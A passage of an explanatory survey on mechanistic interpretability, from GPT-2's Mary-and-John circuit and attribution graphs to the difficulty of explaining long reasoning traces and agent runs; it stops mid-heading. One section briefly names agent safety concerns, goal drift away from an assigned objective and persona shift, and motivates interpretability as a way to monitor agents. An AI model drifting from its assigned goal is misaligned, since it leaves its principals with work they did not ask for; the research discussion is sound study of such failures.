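# Mechanistic interpretability of long conversations and AI agents

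## Why most findings concern one forward pass, and what an agent's run adds

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers examine the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, and try to recover from them a procedure that a person can follow. In a behavioural study, researchers instead vary the input, read the output and infer the cause without looking inside the network.

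Most of the detailed findings are about language models, and most of these are about how a model arrives at a single word after a short prompt. The same models now also run as agents, which browse websites, write code or operate other software over many steps with little human input. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, note that the field's successful explanations come mostly from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that existing work on sequential decisions has kept to toy environments or static settings. A textbook chapter on interpretability for agents, in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), likewise sets out to teach methods that came out of work on single predictions: sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and activation patching.

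### The transformer and its forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Researchers still use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small enough to examine thoroughly. It receives the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as fourteen tokens. For each token, it looks up a vector (a list of 768 numbers), adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the sum through twelve layers.

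Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector at each position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the vector at one layer and position an activation.

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small contains twelve heads. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. If the query at the final "to" matches the key at "Mary", the head copies information about Mary to the end of the sentence. No position can draw on text that comes after it.

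After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, and these probabilities are the whole result of one forward pass. To produce a longer text, software outside the network draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass.

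### Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small continues the sentence above with "Mary". The right answer is a single token, so one forward pass contains the entire computation, and the experimenter knows in advance which position to look at.

Success is also easy to express as a number. Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong name, "John", from the logit of the right one, "Mary". This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with varying names, places and objects. A difference of *d* makes the right name e^*d* times as probable as the wrong one, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. Yet the probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because the model also gives probability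 to other words. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to continue with a name at all.

Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with one that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", where no single name is the obvious answer. Such a pair makes activation patching possible. The researcher runs the model on both sentences, replaces one activation in the Mary run (such as the output of a single attention head) with the activation from the same place in the other run, recomputes everything downstream and measures the logit difference. If it drops sharply, the answer depends on information the head was carrying. Wang and colleagues mainly used path patching, a refinement that changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen later component and leaves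 the head's other effects unchanged.

Working backwards from the output, they assembled a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a final group, the "name mover" heads, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name.

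This remains one of the most complete explanations of a natural behaviour in a language model, but it has gaps. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, "backup" heads that had been idle took over the copying, so the circuit researchers find depends on which parts they have switched off. They left the feed-forward layers out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task when all but the first are removed. The circuit also failed the hardest of their own tests. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a transformer with only one layer and two heads can learn a simplified version of the task perfectly. We can therefore infer little from the 26 heads in GPT-2 small about how another model would do the task.

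The sentence remains popular despite this. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again for reasons that would also have applied in 2022: a single-token answer is easy to score, the template varies along controlled dimensions, and there is earlier work to compare with. These are good reasons, but choosing tasks this way favours behaviour that fits into one forward pass.

### Features, probes and steering

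Attention heads are parts of the network's design, but many researchers would rather describe a computation in terms of concepts. Single neurons are poor units for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. These researchers instead look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for a concept a person can name. For the same task, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports a feature in GPT-2 small for "the name that comes straight after *and*".

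Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, has a dictionary of 131,072 features and uses 64 of them for each token. An SAE learns its dictionary from example text, so its features reflect what was common in that text.

The "after *and*" feature shows what this finer view can add. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", Mary's name follows "and", and the name movers can use the feature to find it. Swapping the first two names leaves the answer as "Mary", but her name no longer follows "and", so the model must find it another way. Earlier work had treated the two sentences as instances of one template, but the same answer can have different causes even within fourteen tokens.

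A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Aghzal and colleagues trained one to predict, from the activation at the last token of a prompt, whether a web agent is about to name a page element that does not exist. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it. Steering tests this by adding or limiting a direction in the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. Aghzal and colleagues steered the web agent by pushing its activations towards the side that their probe associated with valid actions. Attribution graphs extend the circuit idea to features by mapping how active features influenced one another and the output in one forward pass.

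### The loop that makes a model an agent

An agent is a language model inside a loop, which Aghzal and colleagues formalize as follows. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as the contents of a web page, and software encodes it as tokens xₜ. A history hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) combines these tokens with whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps. The model then produces an action aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ), where π is called the policy. The action changes the environment to Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ), which supplies the next observation. A trajectory is the full, ordered record of a run's observations, reasoning, actions and tool results.

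The notation hides the source of the difficulty, which is that an action is a string of tokens and each token takes a forward pass. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, one application of π can take thousands of passes. An explanation of the action has to combine explanations of all these passes, or at least of the ones that mattered. Combining them is called composition.

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier draft of the same work by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, gives a good example. An agent is asked to use espn.com to find Cristiano Ronaldo's statistics for Portugal in all the World Cups. It searches Google for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics", clicks on "Cristiano Ronaldo" and ends up on Wikipedia. Both actions are well formed. A researcher could work out which attention heads copied "Ronaldo" into the click command and be no closer to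 knowing why the agent is on the wrong website. The cause is more likely to be in the search query, which had already left out espn.com.

The draft calls this a trajectory-level failure and contrasts it with surface-level failures, such as an action missing its closing parenthesis. A missing parenthesis is visible in the tokens, and researchers have isolated the mechanisms behind several such errors. The draft acknowledges that many real cases will fall in between.

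### How one forward pass affects the next

Inside the model, information moves from one forward pass to later ones through two channels: the sampled token and the stored keys and values of the attention heads.

The sampled token is one choice out of some 50,000, so it carries less than 16 bits of information, and it does not record how close the runner-up came. It is also drawn at random from the model's probabilities. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, so a correct account of why "Mary" outscores "John" is not enough to predict the next word. This hardly matters in a single-token experiment, because the researcher reads the scores and never samples a token. But when an agent runs, one sampled token can determine which website it opens, and everything after that depends on the choice.

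The stored keys and values are a much wider channel than the text. Attention heads at a new position read the keys and values from all earlier positions, which software normally keeps in memory to avoid computing them again. GPT-2 small stores 18,432 of these numbers per token (twelve layers, with 768 numbers each for keys and values). Something the model worked out while processing an early token can therefore influence a much later one without ever appearing in the text. The same network could recompute the stored vectors from the same tokens, but a person who reads only the text does not see them.

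How far this channel reaches depends on the software around the model. The web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied gets a new prompt at every step, containing the task, the current page and at most the last three steps. Once a page drops out of the prompt, its keys and values are gone too, and only what the agent wrote about it can remain. A chat system that keeps the whole conversation in the prompt loses nothing this way. So two agents built on the same model may need different explanations for the same kind of lapse.

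An agent's run includes an environment outside the model. When the agent clicks a link, a server runs its own code and returns a page, which enters the next prompt. The model's activations don't record what happened on the server. Effects in the environment can also outlast anything in the model. For example, if the agent deletes a file, it stays deleted regardless of what later forward passes compute.

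### How long the runs are, and what can go wrong in them

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks do not give reliable values above 16 hours.

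The figure measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent runs unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

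A long task, in METR's sense, has steps that depend on one another. A typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers. Explaining each step of a long task in isolation would miss how the steps depend on one another.

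The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The ratio between this and METR's 16 hours has no exact meaning, because the model and the tasks differ. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that a tenfold increase in human time raises difficulty much more at some points on the scale than at others. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a good part of what agents achieve depends on the text and tool results they accumulate during a run.

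Several safety concerns are about this accumulation. In goal drift, an agent gradually moves away from its assigned objective without abandoning it at any single step. In persona shift, the character in which a model answers, normally a helpful assistant, changes over the turns of a conversation. A turn is one contribution by the user, the model or a tool. An agent may also make an early decision whose harm appears much later. For example, it might misjudge what a command will do, build twenty correct steps on that mistake, and only then cause damage.

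Tests of behaviour can catch all of these when they occur. Aghzal and colleagues object in their draft that such tests show when an agent fails but not why, and may miss rare failures. If researchers knew the mechanism by which a model commits to a plan, they could monitor it and step in before the plan affected the outside world, which is a reason to look for it. But the move from the Mary and John example to agents puts in doubt whether there is any such mechanism compact enough to monitor.

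### Three assumptions that agents break

The draft attributes the difficulty to three assumptions, mostly unstated, that the successful circuit studies shared: localisability, stationarity and a closed system. The 2026 paper keeps the first two under the same names but reduces the third to a remark that the model and environment jointly determine a failure.

Localisability is the assumption that a small set of components and token positions, within a single step, accounts for the behaviour. Grammatical agreement fits it well. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The key to the cabinet is on the table" differ only in the subject and its verb, so a researcher can start at the subject and trace its influence to the parts of the network that determine the verb. An agent's fifth click, however, may depend on the task, the current page and its own earlier actions together, and researchers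 often have no basis for guessing which of them mattered. The computation may also be spread over many components, each with so small an effect that disturbing it alone reveals nothing. The difference is one of degree, since even GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over for disabled ones, which complicates testing one component at a time.

Stationarity means that the conditions of measurement stay the same from one step to the next, which gives a fixed baseline for comparison. When a researcher replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about location, the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome while the rest of the prompt stays the same. An agent's prompt, however, changes after every action. If the agent searches ESPN in one run and Google in another, the two prompts contain different pages and histories by the fourth step. A given position in one prompt then has no counterpart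 in the other, so swapping activations between them no longer tests a specific hypothesis.

The weights do not change during a run, and a researcher can always freeze one forward pass, together with its exact text, and patch within it. But without stationarity, comparisons across steps, and between runs that have diverged, become unsound. This matters most when the cause of a failure lies many steps back. If the agent made the wrong decision at step *t* − *k* and executed the following *k* steps properly, an analysis of step *t*, where the failure shows, examines the wrong forward pass.

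The closed-system assumption is that everything needed for the explanation is inside the model. This is trivially true in the Mary and John example, because nothing happens after the answer. But a web agent may click the same button on two occasions, with identical internal computations, and succeed at a busy hour but fail during maintenance. The draft says that current methods offer no way to reason about causes that cross the boundary between the model and its environment. This claim is strongest for outcomes. To explain why a booking never went through, a researcher might need the website's logs as well as the model's activations. For a single action, the usual methods can at least begin with the prompt, which already contains everything the environment has contributed up to that moment.

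## Attribution graphs: the cost of tracing one token, then many

Once a researcher has picked one forward pass from an agent's run, they still have to explain it, in a model far larger than GPT-2 small. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a general method, developed at Anthropic, that produces an attribution graph from a prompt and one output token. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

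One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence during training. The output is the same either way, so we can't tell from the text alone which happened.

### A substitute for the feed-forward layers

Single neurons are poor units for tracing, so Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using only a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

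Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the true output of the feed-forward layer there. The transcoder first computes the feature activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where E(ℓ) is a learned encoder matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then predicts the output as

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where D(k→ℓ) is a learned decoder matrix for what the features of layer *k* write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ), plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

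The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. But researchers only need to train the transcoder once per model, and can then trace as many prompts as they like.

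Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

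Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which *Circuit Tracing* describes. It keeps the transcoder but copies the attention patterns (how strongly each head attended to each position) and the normalisation factors (which rescale the residual stream) from the original model's forward pass and holds them fixed. At every layer and position, it also adds the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

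With the corrections, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly. It is built to match, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same mechanism.

### What an edge measures

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one linear, so a single number can express it. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, each at a particular token position, the edge weight is

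A(s→t) = aₛ · Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ,

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one just before the target's. The symbols mean the following:

- aₛ is the activation of the source feature.
- dₛ(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, the direction it adds to the residual stream there.
- eₜ is the target's encoder vector, the direction to which the target responds.
- J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change at the source's position in layer ℓ carries over to the target's position and layer. It includes only routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear in the graph as separate edges.

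In an example with invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2, and one attention head connects it to a target feature at the last token. The head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6. It also transforms the "Dallas" feature's vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.5 with the target feature's encoder vector. The edge weight is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

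### Pruning and reading the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the software scores each node by its influence on the output through all paths. It takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to one. If M is the resulting matrix, M² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total M + M² + M³ + … equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, so the software can compute it without listing every path.

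By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Pruning also makes the graph less complete. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a looser one. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger.

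A researcher then labels the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and groups similar ones by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku appears to use both the direct route and the two-step route through "Texas".

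Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanism in an attribution graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. These times apply when the method works. The researchers found its results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They argue that the effort is worthwhile partly because simpler tools, such as probes, require researchers to start with a hypothesis.

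### Checking the graph against the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing feature activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses "Texas" as an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer.

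A broader test went less well. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the effects differed even more in size than in direction. In a separate test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.

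The graph thus shows fairly well which features matter to which others, but it is poor at predicting the exact effect of a change many layers later. The tests in the case studies do not require that precision, because the researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and often picked the range of layers with the largest effect. If explanations already lose accuracy within one forward pass, they are a weak basis for explaining behavior across thousands of passes.

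### Where the answer is missing from the graph

Some graphs contain little besides error nodes in the part of the prompt being studied. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using garbled spelling and mixed capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. The transcoder had seen little such text in training. Tool output in an agent's run, such as log files or minified code, may cause similar problems.

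Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be the cause of a behavior. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why it invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why these features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out by default. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an unknown one. To explain why an agent failed to check its work, a researcher would first have to guess which inactive feature should have been active.

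Every graph starts from a chosen output token, so the method suits behaviour that a single word can capture. Researchers can sometimes write the prompt to make this possible. In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the best soup ingredient "in one word", so the model had to express its whole choice in a single answer. When an agent gradually drops part of its task over forty steps, no single token captures the change.

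### What a long run would cost

To build a graph, the software runs a backward pass (a sweep through the network in reverse) for each feature, which gives the weights of all edges into that feature. These passes use most of the compute, and the total grows linearly with the number of active features in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token.

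Suppose each token has 200 active features. A 50-token prompt then has 10,000 active features and needs about 10,000 backward passes. A 100,000-token agent run has 20 million active features and needs about 20 million passes, which would take 231 days if run one after another at one second each. Each pass also covers a context 2,000 times as long. If the compute per pass grows only in proportion to context length, the full graph takes four million times as much compute as the short prompt's graph.

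Much of this work could be reused for other output tokens. Appending text does not change the features at earlier positions or the edges between them, because each position depends only on the text up to that point. One full graph of the run could therefore cover every token in it, with a few extra passes for each output. The work can't be reused this way when an agent gets a fresh prompt at every step, though those prompts are usually shorter.

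Pruning and reading must start again for each output token, since different nodes matter to different tokens. If the model wrote 10,000 of the 100,000 tokens, then at one to two hours per graph, one person would need 10,000 to 20,000 hours to read them all, or roughly five to ten years of full-time work. That doesn't include any checking by intervention. If results on Haiku are a guide, most of the graphs would not give a satisfying answer.

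For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph adaptively. The software starts at the output and finds the nodes that feed it directly. It then traces back from whichever nodes have the most influence so far, and stops after a set number. The number of passes therefore depends on this limit rather than on the length of the text. With a limit of 5,000 features, the 100,000-token run would need 4,000 times fewer passes than the full graph. But each pass would still cover the whole context, so under the same assumptions the graph would take about 1,000 times as much compute as the full graph of the 50-token prompt.

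That makes it feasible to trace a single token of a long run if its causes are concentrated. Nodes that the search never explores count as errors, so if a decision depends on many weak influences scattered across the run, most of them will go unexplained.

### Frozen attention and Aunt Sally

An attribution graph shows what a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the earlier position. In the invented Dallas example, the attention weight of 0.6 was given. This weakness also grows with length, and more computing power would not fix it.

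Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features on the earlier "Sally" connect directly to the output. The graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word occurs earlier in the text, not why the model attended to it, which is what needs explaining.

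Earlier research on small models had found the mechanism, known as an induction head. One head copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". When "Aunt" occurs again, a second head matches it with this information and attends to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a step backwards on this example.

When a prompt is only a dozen words long, a person can guess the mechanism. Suppose instead that an agent's context contains thirty file paths, and the agent edits the wrong file. With frozen attention, the graph would connect the path in the command to the same path earlier in the context, which is already visible in the transcript. It would not explain why the attention heads attended to that path rather than one of the other twenty-nine.

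Looking up earlier text in this way is a large part of what an agent does over a long run. Lindsey and colleagues saw signs of it even on their short prompts. Their pruned graphs often had nodes in all layers at the last token but only in the earlier layers at other tokens. This suggests that the model first fetches information from earlier text and then does most of its computation at the last position. A long context contains far more text to fetch from, and the graph doesn't show how the model selects what to fetch.

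The usual interventions don't solve this problem, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed in those experiments. The experiments therefore don't show whether changing a feature would have made a head attend elsewhere.

### Attributing attention itself

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap four months later. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the activations behind both are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

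score = Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢ cⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

Here bᵢ and cⱼ are the activations of features on the query and key sides, fᵢ and gⱼ are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term means this pair of features makes the head attend more to the position.

A researcher also needs to know which attention heads carried a given edge. This is impractical with transcoders, because an edge can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, so they can calculate each head's share. However, this method loses the linear treatment of the feed-forward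 layers that transcoders allow, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt being traced.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of these heads, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They probably had to change so many heads because other heads took over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

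They also explained Haiku's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had shown only that Haiku answered "B" because of the letter B in the prompt. The new analysis found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, which are active on 1945. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed Haiku's answer to that option.

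It is less clear how far this carries over to long contexts. As another illustration, if 100 features are active on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each position one head might attend to, and a billion pairs over 100,000 positions. Researchers could sort the pairs by size and discard most of them, but positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand. They also left out the influence of word order on attention, which they note should matter when a text mentions several people with titles, as long texts often do.

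### Graphs in use in 2026

Work from 2026 has made the graphs easier to produce and read, mostly on short texts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading. It traces the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, without a transcoder, citing earlier evidence that circuits of neurons are about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the five highest output logits with respect to that activation. The method drops neurons that contribute less than 0.5% of the total. It then groups neurons with similar inputs and effects, and language models describe each group.

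Another model uses each description to predict the group's behaviour, and the description's score is the correlation between those predictions and the true values. On prompts like the Dallas one, machine descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average and human ones 0.78. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, machines scored 0.81 and humans 0.65. If this holds on less familiar tasks, computing time could replace the hours of reading. But ADAG also blocks gradients through the query and key parts of attention, so it has the Aunt Sally problem too.

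Arora and colleagues also measured how much of the preceding text a neuron responds to. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, the relevant text was often further back. They cut every document to 128 tokens for this test, so the true range could be much longer.

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to predict whether each line of model-written code was correct, without reading any of the graphs. They had Gemma-2-2B-it, a model with about two billion parameters, write solutions to short programming tasks in Python, Java and C++, and built one graph per line of code. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as its density and the influence of its error nodes, and trained a classifier on these statistics. They identified the important nodes with a single backward pass from the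 output instead of the influence matrix.

He and colleagues report that the classifier beat methods based on the model's confidence and on how its activations change from layer to layer. But the graphs for correct and incorrect lines differ only moderately. The number of active features differs between them with an effect size of about 0.5, so the two groups overlap heavily. The labels came from GPT-4o, another language model, so the classifier learned to match GPT-4o's labels, including the mistaken ones.

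This gives up much of what made attribution graphs attractive. Like a probe, a classifier on graph statistics can flag a suspicious line, but someone still has to find out what went wrong there. He and colleagues did correct some faulty code by changing individual nodes, which suggests that the graphs contain causes of the errors as well as symptoms. Running the code against tests is an obvious behavioural alternative, though He and colleagues object that good tests take a lot of work to write and miss unusual cases. But their graphs take a lot of computation, even for programs of a few lines.

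For long outputs, some researchers ask only which parts of the input mattered to the answer, without tracing the features in between. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces a method of this kind, FlashTrace, for models that reason at length before they answer. Older tools become extremely slow on such text. They also tend to attribute the answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning, when the user wants to trace it to the original input.

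## Reasoning traces: joining explanations of single tokens

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is the simplest long behaviour to explain, because the model produces all of it without input from websites or tools.

In an example from *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked an open reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first takes a shortcut, multiplying the five base-16 digits by four binary digits each to get 20. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal, which gives 419,430, and from that it gets 19 binary digits. It then compares the two answers, rechecks its arithmetic and explains in sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count (the first 6 is 110, not 0110).

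A researcher could build an attribution graph for every token of this trace, but the graphs together might not explain why the model answered 19.

### Why the explanations should add up

The case for composition rests on the two channels between forward passes, the sampled token and the stored keys and values. If wₜ is the token at position *t* and cₜ stands for the keys and values stored up to that point, one pass computes

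(pₜ₊₁, cₜ) = F(cₜ₋₁, wₜ),

where pₜ₊₁ contains the probabilities from which software draws the next token, and F is the same network every time. A complete explanation of one pass covers both its outputs, and these are all that the next pass receives. The next explanation can therefore start where the last one ended, and so on to the final answer. Only the random draws remain unexplained, and a researcher can simply record those.

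Attribution graphs can be joined in this way. The graph for "19" starts from all the earlier tokens. The model wrote many of these itself, and each token it wrote is the output of an earlier graph. Joining the graphs at these tokens would let a researcher trace "19" back through "419,430" to the question. The graph for "19" also contains features at earlier positions, so the joined graph would include the stored keys and values.

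The argument is sound, but it depends on complete explanations of each token. Current attribution graphs are incomplete because they contain error nodes and don't explain the attention patterns. Even better graphs might not be enough. Each run is only one of many that sampling could have produced, small errors may accumulate, an early change alters all the later text, and a list of what caused each token may not give the reason for the output as a whole.

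### One run among many

Bogdan and colleagues picked ten maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Complete graphs of both traces would explain how each reached its answer, given the tokens sampled, but not the model's success rate on the problem, which depends on all the traces it could have written. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims.

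Both groups rely on resampling, which varies only the text and does not look inside the model. To measure how much a sentence S matters, Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations that keep S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence T in its place. They discard the cases where T means much the same as S, and compare the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | T) ‖ p(answer | S)].

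D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In a made-up example, if the model answers "19" in 80% of the continuations with S and in 30% of those without it, and answers "20" in all the others, the importance of S is 0.58.

In the base-16 trace, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Across the 20 traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more than sentences that did calculations. This makes sense because once the model has chosen a calculation, it will usually carry it out whichever words it uses.

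Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence produces about 14,400 continuations per trace. If these are typically as long as the text they replace, one trace requires about 30 million new tokens.

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 short answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 questions. They grouped the answers by meaning and by attributions, which measure how strongly each of the model's internal features on the prompt raised the scores of the answer's tokens.

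To test an explanation, they strengthened or weakened the most important features for one answer and measured the effect on other answers in the same group. The rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings, when the features came from the group's most central answer, and 0.10 to 0.22 when they came from a random member. An explanation of one sampled answer therefore carried over rather weakly to similar answers. The central answer's advantage may not be general, because central and random answers did about equally well on multiple-choice questions with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

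### How errors multiply

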